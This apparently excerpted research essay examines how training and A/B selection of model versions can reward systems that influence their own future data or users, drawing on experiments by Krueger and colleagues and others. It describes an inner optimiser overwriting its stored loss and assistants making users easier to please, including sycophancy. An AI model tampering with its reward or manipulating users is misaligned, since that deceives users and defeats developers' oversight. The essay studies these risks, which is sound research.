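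The optimal coin model is one such case, since it forecasts 90 per cent when the true chance is 80 per cent. It is scored by squared error, which is a proper scoring rule. Under another proper rule, the logarithmic one used to train language models to predict text, the best forecast for the same coin is about 84 per cent and the true chance is about 78.5 per cent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023), which grew out of the posts, reports that errors in its toy simulations often exceeded 5 to 10 per cent.

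Treutlein and Hudson's sequel, *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), restores the stop-gradient. They prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. A forecaster that follows only the learning term can therefore settle only on forecasts that are accurate once made. They consider this forecaster safer because it reports what it believes and doesn't choose among fixed points to raise its score.

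The fixed point that retraining reaches then depends on where it started and on the details of the procedure, and it may not be a good one. Miller and colleagues give an example in which every model is stable. The outcome varies randomly around whatever average the model predicts, and it varies more when the prediction is higher. For instance, users of a planning tool might take about as long over a job as the tool estimates, with more variation when the estimate is longer. The average outcome then matches any estimate, so the learning term is zero everywhere and retraining never changes the estimate, even though an estimate of zero would give the lowest loss.

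Whether there is a stop-gradient depends on how training computes its updates. Treutlein and Hudson assume that each update is based on how a slightly different forecast would have scored on the observed outcome. Reinforcement learning often compares the scores of different outputs instead. With such an update (a policy gradient), a coin forecaster that tried both 77 and 90 per cent would score better with 90, because the coins respond to each forecast before it is scored. The forecaster would end up at the performative optimum.

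Training a chat assistant on live users' ratings can reinforce an answer for changing the user before they rate it, as in the simulated conversations about smoking. If the reward comes from a fixed reward model instead, the update reflects neither the user's reaction to the current answer nor any effect on the data the company uses to build its next reward model.

### Which patterns get the credit

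Demski's essay explains why an ordinary learner tends not to acquire influence over its later data. Suppose a neural network answers two questions in turn, and can improve its overall performance by answering the first slightly worse to make the second much easier. The first update weakens the pattern that does this, because its answer was worse than it could have been. When the network does well on the second question, the second update strengthens whatever produced that answer, but not whatever made the question easy.

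The same pattern might both make a later question easy and answer it, in which case the later gain would strengthen the manipulation too. Demski thinks this situation is fragile, because other patterns in the network can answer the easy question just as well without having sacrificed anything to make it easy. Demski likens these patterns to parasites. The credit spreads over all of the patterns that answer the question, so the manipulating pattern's share may not make up for what it lost by manipulating.

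Suppose a learner combines several predictors, and after each outcome it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to that outcome. On odd rounds the manipulator gives the right answer a probability of only 0.4, though it could have given 0.5. This makes the next question so easy that any competent predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The parasite gives 0.5 on odd rounds and 0.9 on even ones. Manipulation helps the learner as a whole, because over two rounds the right answers get a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if no predictor manipulates. Yet the manipulator's weight relative to the parasite's shrinks by a factor of 0.8 every two rounds. Even if it starts with 99 times the parasite's weight, it falls behind after 21 pairs of rounds. As its weight shrinks, it influences the learner's answers less,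 until the questions become hard again.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, suggested a simpler explanation: training treats its examples as independent draws, so it cannot represent the effect of one answer on the next question. Demski replied that independence isn't essential. Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its past predictions, doesn't assume independence, and manipulating hypotheses still lose to parasites there. They lose because the learner scores each hypothesis on every prediction, regardless of which hypothesis produced the output at the time. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon, by contrast, tracks which action came before which reward, so it can credit an early sacrifice for a later gain. The argument also doesn't guarantee that every learner with γ = 0 will be short-sighted, since Krueger and colleagues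 found that a method called Q-learning sometimes isn't.

Another commenter objected that evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best of many models, should favour manipulation after all, but later withdrew the argument. If all the models in the population face the same data, one that makes the data easier helps its rivals as much as itself. It gains an advantage over them only when each model has its own data. The credit-assignment argument therefore supports a claim about updates within one shared stream of data, and doesn't automatically apply to a comparison between models that serve separate groups of users.

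### Models with goals of their own

The argument covers only what updates strengthen, so a trained model might still pursue influence. Wei Dai raised this in the first comment on *Partial Agency*. Training could produce an *inner optimiser*, a model that searches for outputs that achieve some goal. Its goal might be a low value in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. For a long time the best way to achieve this would be to answer well, so training would not select against the goal. Once the model is capable enough, it might find an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the stored number. Such a model could be entirely myopic, or short-sighted, since it tampers only with its *current* loss. Demski agreed that myopia is therefore a weaker property than changing beliefs to fit the world and never the world to fit beliefs.

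One reply found the scenario unlikely because inner optimisers should acquire goals that are simple to state in terms of their inputs, much as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain instead of a concern for spreading their DNA. A goal about a memory location would need a detailed model of the computer. Wei Dai answered that simple goals would fit varied training data less well, so enough training should eventually favour the complicated goal. Another commenter described how a good goal might turn into a bad one if a model that aims at accurate answers learns that accuracy and the number in memory always go together, and gradually comes to aim at the number instead.

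Demski thought the sceptical reply was probably right, but the essay concedes that an inner optimiser is a single coherent structure that both sets up an advantage and exploits it. Parasites don't know enough to profit easily from its plans, which removes the competition that the credit-assignment argument relies on. Shah added that a model that reasons well and really is pursuing some goal across time could go through the same arguments and stop being short-sighted.

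No experiment settled this exchange, but it shows that the argument is strong for a network made of many loosely related patterns, where a definite mechanism works against cross-example influence. If a model already plans towards a goal, the mechanism means only that training gives it no extra push towards influencing later data. Wei Dai's scenario also concerns tampering within a single training run, so it adds a danger to the release cycle without explaining how the cycle itself would select for influence.

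### What it takes to follow the steering term

To minimise performative risk deliberately, a developer has to compare releases. Replacing θ = 0 with θ = 0.2 raised the chance of heads for coins marked +1 by 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.2 gives ε = 0.25, from which the developer can calculate the optimum. Plain retraining produces both releases in its first two rounds but does not include this comparison.

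Izzo and colleagues' method, performative gradient descent, accounts for the model's influence on its data. After several rounds of ordinary retraining, the developer uses the past releases to estimate how the data changed as the parameters changed, then adds a term for this effect to each later update. In a simulation where spammers adapt to a filter, the method gave a loss about 9 per cent lower than repeated gradient descent. In a regression problem whose stable point lay far from the optimum, the loss was less than a tenth as large. The developer must know the general form of the data's distribution, for example a bell curve whose centre moves. The method also needs at least as many past releases as the model has parameters, so it can't be applied directly to the weights of a language model.

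In Miller and colleagues' two-stage method, the developer first releases a series of randomly chosen models and fits a linear relation between their parameters and the resulting data. The developer then releases a neutral model to record how people behave without any influence. Using the fitted relation and this baseline data, the developer can simulate the data that any other model would produce and find the best model without further releases. In a credit-scoring simulation, this took a few thousand samples, while a method that tried nearby models and compared their losses had not fully converged after a million.

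Such methods depend on knowing how people react to a model, which other work tries to estimate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes estimating the costs and benefits that people weigh when they respond to a model, and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) re-estimates the shift in the data as new models are deployed.

Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, do without a picture of people's reactions altogether. At each step the developer:

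1. collects data under the current model, which is enough to work out the learning term for any nearby candidate
2. releases one slightly altered variant for each parameter and measures how the *current* model's loss changes on each variant's data, which gives the steering term
3. uses both to choose a new model within a limited distance of the old one
4. releases that model and checks whether the loss fell by as much as predicted, accepting the move if the prediction was good enough and otherwise staying put and trying a shorter one.

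In experiments, methods with a built-in model of people's reactions needed less data when that model was accurate, while the method without one kept working even when such a model was inaccurate. This method requires many releases, since a model with d parameters needs d + 1 further ones at every step. It is also guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, which need not be the best model overall.

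A developer can rule out some alternatives without releasing them to real people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describes a search that, after each release, tests all candidates on the resulting data. If people react only mildly to small changes in a model, there is a limit to how much better a candidate could do after its own release than it did in the test. The developer can discard candidates that would still do too poorly even with that much improvement.

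A company couldn't release a variant of a chat assistant for each of its billions of weights, but it could release variants for a handful of training settings, such as how much a thumbs up counts in the reward. A long enough A/B test of those variants would include the steering term even if no one had considered steering. Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar case, which they trace to the work of Krueger and colleagues, in which a developer searches over learning algorithms and keeps those with the best total score over a whole run. Even if every update within the run has a stop-gradient, the search doesn't, so it selects for algorithms whose forecasts make the world easier to predict.

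## Experiments in which selection between learners rewards influence

The claim that a search over learners can select for influence rests largely on experiments that Krueger and colleagues published in 2020. They built two tiny tasks in which a learner can either score well in the intended way or give up some performance now to make the next round easier. They trained short-sighted learners on these tasks, first without an outer loop and then with one. The loss, reward and model stayed the same, so any change in behaviour had to come from the outer loop.

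The tasks are called unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of software. A learner fails if it uses the influence available to it. The tasks are deliberately simple so that a learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

### Population-based training

The main outer loop in the experiments was population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Developers normally use it to tune *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update) that ordinary training leaves alone. It works like this:

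1. Each learner trains for T steps in its own copy of the environment. T is called the interval.
2. The outer loop scores every learner. In both unit tests, the score was the learner's performance on the last step of the interval only.
3. The outer loop overwrites the lowest-scoring fifth of the learners with copies from the highest-scoring fifth, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
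4. It makes small random changes to every learner's hyperparameters but not to the parameters, and training resumes.

This makes the outer loop more powerful than most tuning methods. It copies trained parameters, so it can spread an influential behaviour directly, without finding settings under which training would produce that behaviour. It also acts many times in a single run. Each learner has its own environment, so a learner that improves its environment keeps the benefit, and the credit-assignment argument against manipulation doesn't apply.

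### A forecast that makes the next round easier

In the first test, the learner receives no input and forecasts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero if the learner's last forecast for y₂ was above 0.5. In that case, a forecast of zero for y₁ is exactly right.

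Forecasting c for a number with mean zero and variance v gives an expected squared error of v + c². A forecast just above 0.5 for y₂ therefore adds about 0.25 to the loss now and removes σ² from the loss in the next round. If a learner repeats the same forecasts every round, its losses are:

| Forecasts for y₁ and y₂ | Loss on y₁ | Loss on y₂ | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | σ² | 1 | 1 + σ² |
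| 0 and just above 0.5 | 0 | about 1.25 | about 1.25 |

Influence improves results in the long run if σ² is greater than 0.25. The inner loop cannot detect this benefit, because it compares each forecast with the number that has just come up and so pulls both forecasts towards zero. In the terms of performative prediction, the first row is the stable point, and the second row is the optimum when σ² is large enough.

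### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Its reward is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
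| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the learner 1/2 more reward than cooperating in the current round. But it also puts the learner in the top row for the next round, where both rewards are lower by 1. Each defection therefore lowers the learner's total reward by 1/2.

If the learner defects with probability p in this round and defected with probability q in the last one, its expected reward in this round is p/2 − q. If it keeps the same policy, q = p and its long-run average reward is −p/2, which is 0 for constant cooperation and −1/2 for constant defection. In the terms of the previous section, but for a reward instead of a loss, the learning term is +1/2 and the steering term is −1. A learner that follows only the learning term should end up defecting.

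Despite its name, "cooperation" is the unwanted behaviour in this test. It means doing worse now to improve the conditions the learner will meet later, as when an assistant gives worse answers so that its users become easier to please. Defection means doing as well as possible in the present situation.

The inner loop was REINFORCE with the discount factor γ set to 0. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The policy was a single number θ, which an S-shaped function converted into a probability of defecting.

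Krueger and colleagues also varied β, the amount that cooperating adds to the immediate reward. The table uses β = −1/2. For any β between −1 and 0, cooperating lowers the immediate reward but raises the long-run reward. At β = 0 it has no effect on the immediate reward, and above 0 it raises both. These easier versions are baselines that help to separate a systematic tendency to cooperate from randomness or poor optimisation.

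### Effects of population size and interval

The learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but often failed both when trained with population-based training and a large population. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found more failures with larger populations and with shorter intervals.

The experimenters attribute the effect of population size to outliers. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that performs exceptionally well through influence, and the outer loop then copies it. In the second test, they drew each learner's starting θ from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4 per cent of learners started out defecting less than a tenth of the time. A population of 10 has a 13 per cent chance of containing at least one such learner, and a population of 100 has a 76 per cent chance. A population of 1,000 will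 contain about 14 on average.

The inner loop works against these outliers, but slowly. Its average push on θ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a learner that defects half the time and 0.09 for one that defects a tenth of the time. With a short interval, the outer loop can copy the cooperative learners before the inner loop has changed them much. The outer loop could also favour low learning rates, because a cooperative learner that updates slowly stays cooperative for longer.

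### The longer time scale

Population-based training produced cooperation even with T = 1, when it scored learners after every step. The failures therefore cannot all be explained by an outer loop that evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. Krueger and colleagues proposed that two mechanisms were at work, and they looked for algorithms that had only one of them.

To isolate the longer time scale, one experiment replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop. The outer loop adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T rounds, while the inner loop remained fully short-sighted. In this setup, learners became cooperative only when T was greater than 1.

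The reward formula explains why the interval matters. Over T rounds with a constant defection probability p, starting from a state left by an earlier policy with probability q, the expected total is

T × p/2 − (T − 1) × p − q = (1 − T/2) × p − q.

The first part is the gain from defecting in each of the T rounds. The second is the loss that each defection causes in the next round, which counts in only T − 1 rounds because the loss from the last defection falls outside the interval. With T = 1, the total rises with p, so the outer loop favours defection, like the inner loop. With T = 2, the gains and losses cancel. With T = 10, the total is −4p − q, and the outer loop favours cooperation. An interval of 100 produced more cooperation than an interval of 10, but the average was still well short of complete cooperation.

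This control shows that the effect isn't specific to copying the best performers. An outer loop that adds up rewards over enough rounds can restore a long-term incentive to learners whose own discount factor is zero.

### The correlation between a policy and the state it left behind

The second mechanism doesn't require the outer loop to look ahead. A learner whose policy changes slowly probably made its last move with much the same policy as it has now, so its expected reward in any single round is p/2 − p, or −p/2. Even a ranking based on one round therefore tends to put the most cooperative learners on top, because their rewards already reflect their earlier cooperation.

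Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always do the same thing, no inner loop, and selection after every round. At first all five cooperate and receive 0. Then learner 1 switches to defection. They follow the first two rounds and describe what happens as a repeating cycle. If one carries on under the same rules, though, the defection dies out:

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Effect of selection |
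|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 becomes a copy of learner 1 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 1 becomes a copy of learner 2, which changes nothing |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 1 becomes a copy of another cooperator, which changes nothing |
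| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | learner 2 becomes a copy of another cooperator, which changes nothing |

From round 7 on, all five cooperate and receive 0 again. Defection spreads at first because a new defector profits from the cooperation that came before it. By round 3, both defectors have to live with their own earlier defections and score below the cooperators. (Where learners tie for the lowest score, the table picks one of them.)

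This means that a company comparing two versions of an assistant could reward influence even in a short trial. If both groups of users were new to their versions, a one-day trial would miss influence that takes a month to develop. But if each group had already used its version for months, a single day's ratings would reflect any influence that version had had on them.

### A Q-learner that sometimes keeps cooperating

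To isolate the correlation mechanism, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning with no outer loop. A Q-learner estimates the reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set γ to 0, so the estimates were average immediate rewards. The learner chose at random 10 per cent of the time so that it would occasionally try the other action.

If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be either action, its estimates would approach 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous move, which makes cooperation look better than it is. Most of the defections in its records follow other defections and earned −1/2, while most of the cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earned 0.

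In three of the five runs in the paper's main text, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time but never settled on cooperation completely. While it cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner defects regularly. Each repeated defection earns −1/2, so the estimate falls again and the learner returns to cooperating.

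Both estimates stayed around −0.07 in these runs, so the average reward must also have been about −0.07. The average reward equals −p/2, where p is the fraction of the time the learner defects, so the learner must have defected about 14 per cent of the time. This agrees with the observed cooperation rates. In the runs that ended in defection, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

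The result depends heavily on how the learner starts. Krueger and colleagues gave it one artificial memory, a defection that followed another defection and earned −1/2, and they set the state before its first move to "cooperated". Without this kind of start, the learner always ended up defecting. Even with it, only 10 of 30 learners went on to cooperate most of the time. Some kept cooperating when the experimenters extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but nobody has proved that they would never stop. The experiment shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. It gives little reason to expect far-sighted behaviour from Q-learners in general, and still less from chat assistants, which developers usually train with policy gradients.

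Economists have found a similar mechanism between two learners. Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies Q-learners that each start with two dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two learners split it equally. A learner always earns more by keeping its money, yet in simulations with large g the learners contributed much of the time. They had no memory of past play, so they could not have been punishing each other for defecting.

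The explanation closely resembles the cycle in the Krueger experiment. When one learner discovers that defecting earns a high reward and starts doing it regularly, the other soon follows, and defecting then earns both of them little. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change, because they rarely try it, so those estimates still reflect the rewards from when both cooperated. Cooperating therefore has the higher estimate again, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two learners' estimates *spontaneous coupling*.

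They prove that in a smoothed version of the game, with both players starting from the same estimates, this can last indefinitely. If the learners explore at a rate below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), some starting estimates lead to defection and others to a resting point where the estimates for the two actions are equal and cooperation is the preferred action at least half the time. The threshold does not depend on the discount factor. With g = 1.8, 10 per cent exploration and no weight on future rewards, by their formula, cooperation is the preferred action about 99 per cent of the time. The coupling disappears if the learners explore enough or update the estimates for both actions equally fast. The proof is for two players, so it doesn't apply directly to Krueger's test, where one player faces its past self, but it explains why the starting point could matter so much.

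Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, help explain why the cooperating Q-learner hovers instead of settling. They study environments in which the reward depends on both the learner's policy and its action. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it chooses is best given that the learner has that policy. Ratifiable policies are the counterpart of performatively stable points. Bell and colleagues prove that learners which estimate the value of actions, as Q-learners do, can converge only to ratifiable policies. In some environments these learners cannot converge to any policy, even though a ratifiable one always exists.

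Krueger's test resembles this setting, because a learner with a steady policy also determines the state it faces. Steady cooperation is not ratifiable in the test, since a learner that always cooperates would gain by defecting. So a Q-learner can keep returning to cooperation, but we shouldn't expect it to cooperate permanently.

### Simulated news readers

In both unit tests, the learner has one way to exert influence, which is always available, always works and benefits the learner one round later. The tests show that an outer loop can produce influence that the inner loop does not optimize for. They cannot show how often a real system would discover a way to influence people, or whether the gain would be large enough to decide a comparison between versions.

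Krueger and colleagues built a third environment that looks more like a real application, although they call it an extremely crude representation of reality. It imitates a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Each round has five steps:

1. A user arrives. The more loyal a type of user is, the more likely the visitor is to be of that type.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts what this user will click on and uses its predicted probabilities to pick an article for the top position.
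3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of this type of user changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. This type's interest in the top article's topic grows slightly, and the simulation rescales its interests so that the others shrink.

Step 4 produces covariate shift and step 5 produces concept shift. Both shifts happen regardless of what the recommender learns, so the simulation cannot be evidence that recommenders change people. It was meant to test whether selection makes these shifts faster or larger.

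Loyalty in particular is self-reinforcing, because more loyal types visit more often and so have more chances to gain loyalty. If a type's interest in the top article is 0.5, one visit raises its loyalty by 0.015. A hundred such visits raise it by 1.5, which multiplies the odds that the next visitor is of this type by about 4.5. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred rounds.

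The experiment compared 20 learners trained with population-based training to 20 trained without it, in 20 trials with matched random seeds. All the learners started with the same users. Every 10 rounds, the outer loop of population-based training scored the learners by prediction accuracy and copied the best over the worst, without adjusting any hyperparameters. Accuracy improved faster with the outer loop. The user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

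Some of this could be a side effect of better recommendations, since a recommender that shows people what they like gains their loyalty sooner. It is therefore more informative to compare learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners trained with the outer loop shifted their users less than ordinary learners did when accuracy was below about 60 per cent, and more when it was above that. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong performers can take advantage of the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

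The exact threshold deserves little weight. The equations in the paper's appendix fix the total length of a user's interests at 1, which limits how predictable clicks can be, so even a perfect recommender could predict at most about 24 per cent of them. Either the simulation used a different rule or "accuracy" means something else, so 60 per cent in the simulation has no clear equivalent on a real news site.

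The results are also harder to interpret because copying could shift the user base even if the outer loop picked recommenders at random. The learners began with identical users, but their user bases diverged during training. When the outer loop copies a recommender that serves one type of user especially well, the copy gets a different set of users and may quickly win the loyalty of that same type among them. A control group with random copying would show how much of the extra shift comes from choosing the most accurate learners, but the experiment compared selection only with training without copying.

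The results held as long as the types of users started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues suspect that when interests change quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning its task, which gives the outer loop less opportunity to reward influence. Context swapping, their proposed remedy, greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the two unit tests but not in the news simulation.

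### Later experiments

Direct follow-ups are scarce. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma test. Other researchers have separately studied influence on people and selection between learners.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), which cites Krueger's work, tested for the shift itself in real people by checking whether talking to a model changed their later judgments. Its experiments compared several ways of finding out what someone wants, including three in which a language model interacts with the person and one in which people write down their own preferences. The researchers compared the labels each group gave to test examples and found no shift. However, each person had only brief contact with a model, and the experiments didn't select models for their effect on people, so the result isn't evidence about whether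 repeated selection would produce such an effect.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) studied selection between language models by simulating markets of twenty language-model agents that earn money by solving arithmetic problems. The agents differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. When an agent goes bankrupt, a slightly altered copy of a successful agent's prompt replaces its own. The agents have no memory, receive no feedback and never learn how the market pays them, so there is no inner loop.

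In a market that rewarded correct answers, the agents reached 94 per cent accuracy and wrote long answers. In a market that charged for every token (a short piece of text) regardless of correctness, their answers became short and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral market without selection, so they could separate the effect of selection from any tendency of the alterations themselves to push prompts in one direction. The news simulation had no such control.

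The experiment shows that selection can change the behaviour of language-model agents without training any of them, and that it can change a trait the market neither rewards nor penalises. Accuracy collapsed only because short answers tend to be wrong. The experiment doesn't test selection for influence, because the agents could not change the problems they would face later. But influence on users could spread in the same way if the versions that win on speed or friendliness also make people more dependent, even if that influence never improved a version's score.

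## When choosing between model versions selects for influence

In population-based training, a program scores the learners and copies the winners. At a company that develops a chat assistant, people choose which version to release by weighing test results against other concerns. Their choices can favour versions that influence users, even if nobody at the company wants that. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general principle that patterns of behaviour spread when they cause their own selection.

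### Four conditions

Suppose a company compares several versions by their users' average approval. For each version, let q be the approval it would get from users it had not changed, and let z be the approval that its influence on users eventually adds. Let k be the share of that change that has happened by the time the company measures approval. Finally, let a be the share of the benefit that goes to the version that caused it, with the rest spread evenly over all the versions in the test. A version's score is then

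q + k[az + (1 − a)z̄],

where z̄ is the average of z over the versions. When version B competes with version A, the z̄ part is the same for both and cancels, so B leads by

Δq + kaΔz,

where Δ means B's value minus A's. If the company builds its next version from the winner, and that version keeps a share h of the winner's influence, then the push towards influence in later versions is proportional to h × k × a × Δz. It vanishes if any of the four factors is zero, so selection for influence has four conditions:

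- *Variation:* the versions differ in how they change users.
- *Inheritance:* the difference carries over to later versions.
- *Timing:* the comparison comes after users have changed.
- *Attribution:* the version that caused the change gets the benefit.

Without inheritance, a developer might still release an influential model version, but later versions would not build on it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on slow selection processes that sit on top of fast learning ones, uses the lack of inheritance to explain why companies don't evolve as species do. Companies vary and bankruptcy removes the weak ones, but a successful company cannot make a faithful copy of itself, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights exactly.

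Selection depends on relative scores, so it matters which learner's score reflects the benefit of an action. Krueger and colleagues explain the effect of context swapping by noting that it passes the benefit of one learner's action to whichever learner enters that environment next, which raises a rival's score.

Even when all four conditions hold, influence decides the comparison only if kaΔz outweighs any disadvantage in q.

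### An illustration with two versions

In this invented example, version A has a steady approval rate of 70 per cent. Version B starts at 69 per cent and gains half a percentage point per week from the users it has changed.

| Test | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 70 | 69 | A leads by 1 |
| Five-week average | 70 | 70 | tie |
| Twelve-week average | 70 | 71.75 | B leads by 1.75 |
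| Twelfth week only | 70 | 74.5 | B leads by 4.5 |
| Twelve-week average, users reassigned at random every week | 71.375 | 70.375 | A leads by 1 |

In the last row, half of the users get B each week, so the average user becomes easier to please by a quarter of a point per week. Both versions benefit equally, and A wins however long the test runs. B still changes users in this test, but this gives it no advantage over A.

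The result holds only if the users B has changed are easier to please in general. If they have only got used to B's style, they will give the extra approval only to B, and B will win the reassigned twelve-week test by 0.375 points. Reassigning users therefore hides the first kind of influence from the comparison but not the second.

### Where developers select

Developers save snapshots of a model during training, called *checkpoints*. If they compare checkpoints on stored prompts, k is zero, as with any fixed test. If the model trains continuously on live users, a late checkpoint benefits from changes that earlier ones made, so picking the highest score favours late checkpoints, whether or not they are influential.

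*Training settings*, such as the weight of a thumbs up in the reward, carry over easily from one model version to the next. They stay in the company's code even if every new version starts from a fresh base model, so a setting that tends to produce influential models can remain in use after all of those models are replaced. Testing settings separately may also miss their combined effects. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI had found each of several changes beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

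*Reward design* can bring a long-term incentive into the inner loop without any long test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, describes how platforms use a *surrogate*, a short-run measure or a combination of several, to predict a long-run outcome such as whether people will still use a service in six months. If a developer used such a prediction as the training reward, even training with γ = 0 would immediately credit an answer for its expected effect months later. The prediction can fail once people optimise for it. One participant described a platform where activity after 7 days predicted activity after 60 days until a team raised the 7-day figure by sending a notification every seven days.

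All four conditions can hold at once in an A/B test, because each group of live users keeps the same version throughout. But companies don't always choose versions this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of Meta's chat characters chose their pre-launch versions mainly by offline measures and checked three of them in small A/B tests.

The decision to keep or withdraw a model often rests on a weaker comparison. If everyone gets the new version at once, the company can only compare ratings before and after the launch, and the new version is rated by users whom its predecessor changed. Users also change for other reasons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on pairs of language models that stayed the same. For English prompts, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. A company might therefore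 withdraw a good model because its users had become more demanding. A control group that keeps the old version would solve this problem, since both groups would become more demanding together.

Attachment to a model can protect it from withdrawal. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion received a personality update. If a company keeps a model because its users would miss it, versions that create attachment last longer. Attribution is nearly complete here, because people are attached to that particular version.

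### How much the length of a test matters

According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical tests on online platforms last between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most run for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms have run tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

Short tests miss most of any slow change. The participants estimated that a new ranking method on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, k is about 15 per cent after one week, 28 per cent after two weeks and 88 per cent after three months.

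Yet most participants thought that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-run ones. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any test in which a statistically significant result had reversed. If chat assistants behave like these platforms, influence that takes weeks to develop will seldom determine which version is chosen.

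Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies tend to end tests with very large effects early, so the long tests aren't a fair sample. The evidence comes mostly from feeds, search engines, streaming and advertising, and they say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. Even a reversal rate of 5 per cent would mean 500 decisions a year at a company that runs 10,000 tests annually, although some of those disagreements would just be noise.

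The known reversals mostly involve the quality of what people see:

- Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries at first, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.
- Facebook removed some quality rules from the feed of a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users.
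- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

In each case a short test favoured the worse product, and a long one favoured the product that gave people a reason to return.

Early reactions can also reflect confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test in which a button on msn.com opened the Mail app instead of the Outlook.com website. Some people kept clicking the button, expecting it to work as before, and the extra clicks faded day by day as they learned what it did. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them.

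A long test can still mislead if it counts only the people who stay. Suppose 70 out of 100 users approve of an assistant and 30 don't. If ten of the dissatisfied users leave, approval rises to 78 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a case by adding invented effects to the click records of 41,768 users. In the simulation, a streaming service puts advertisements between streams, which raises clicks at first but drives people away. The estimated effect on clicks per active user was 0.32 in the first week and 0.02 in the long run, and either figure would have supported launching the advertisements. But the estimated change in the total clicks a user would make before leaving was −0.70.

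### How Google measured what users learn

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured people learning to ignore or notice ads next to search results. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough, because the learned change was small and seasonal shifts or other updates to the system could easily hide it.

Their first solution was to add a *post-period*, in which both groups receive the same system after several months on different ones. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier. But the company gets no results until the treatment has ended.

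To track learning as it happened, Google added another group that also received system B but whose members changed every day. Google drew them from a large pool of people who otherwise saw system A, so they had almost no experience of B. (Google identifies people by browser cookies, so it was actually sampling cookies.) Each day, the fixed group and the fresh group both see B, and the difference between them measures what the fixed group has learned.

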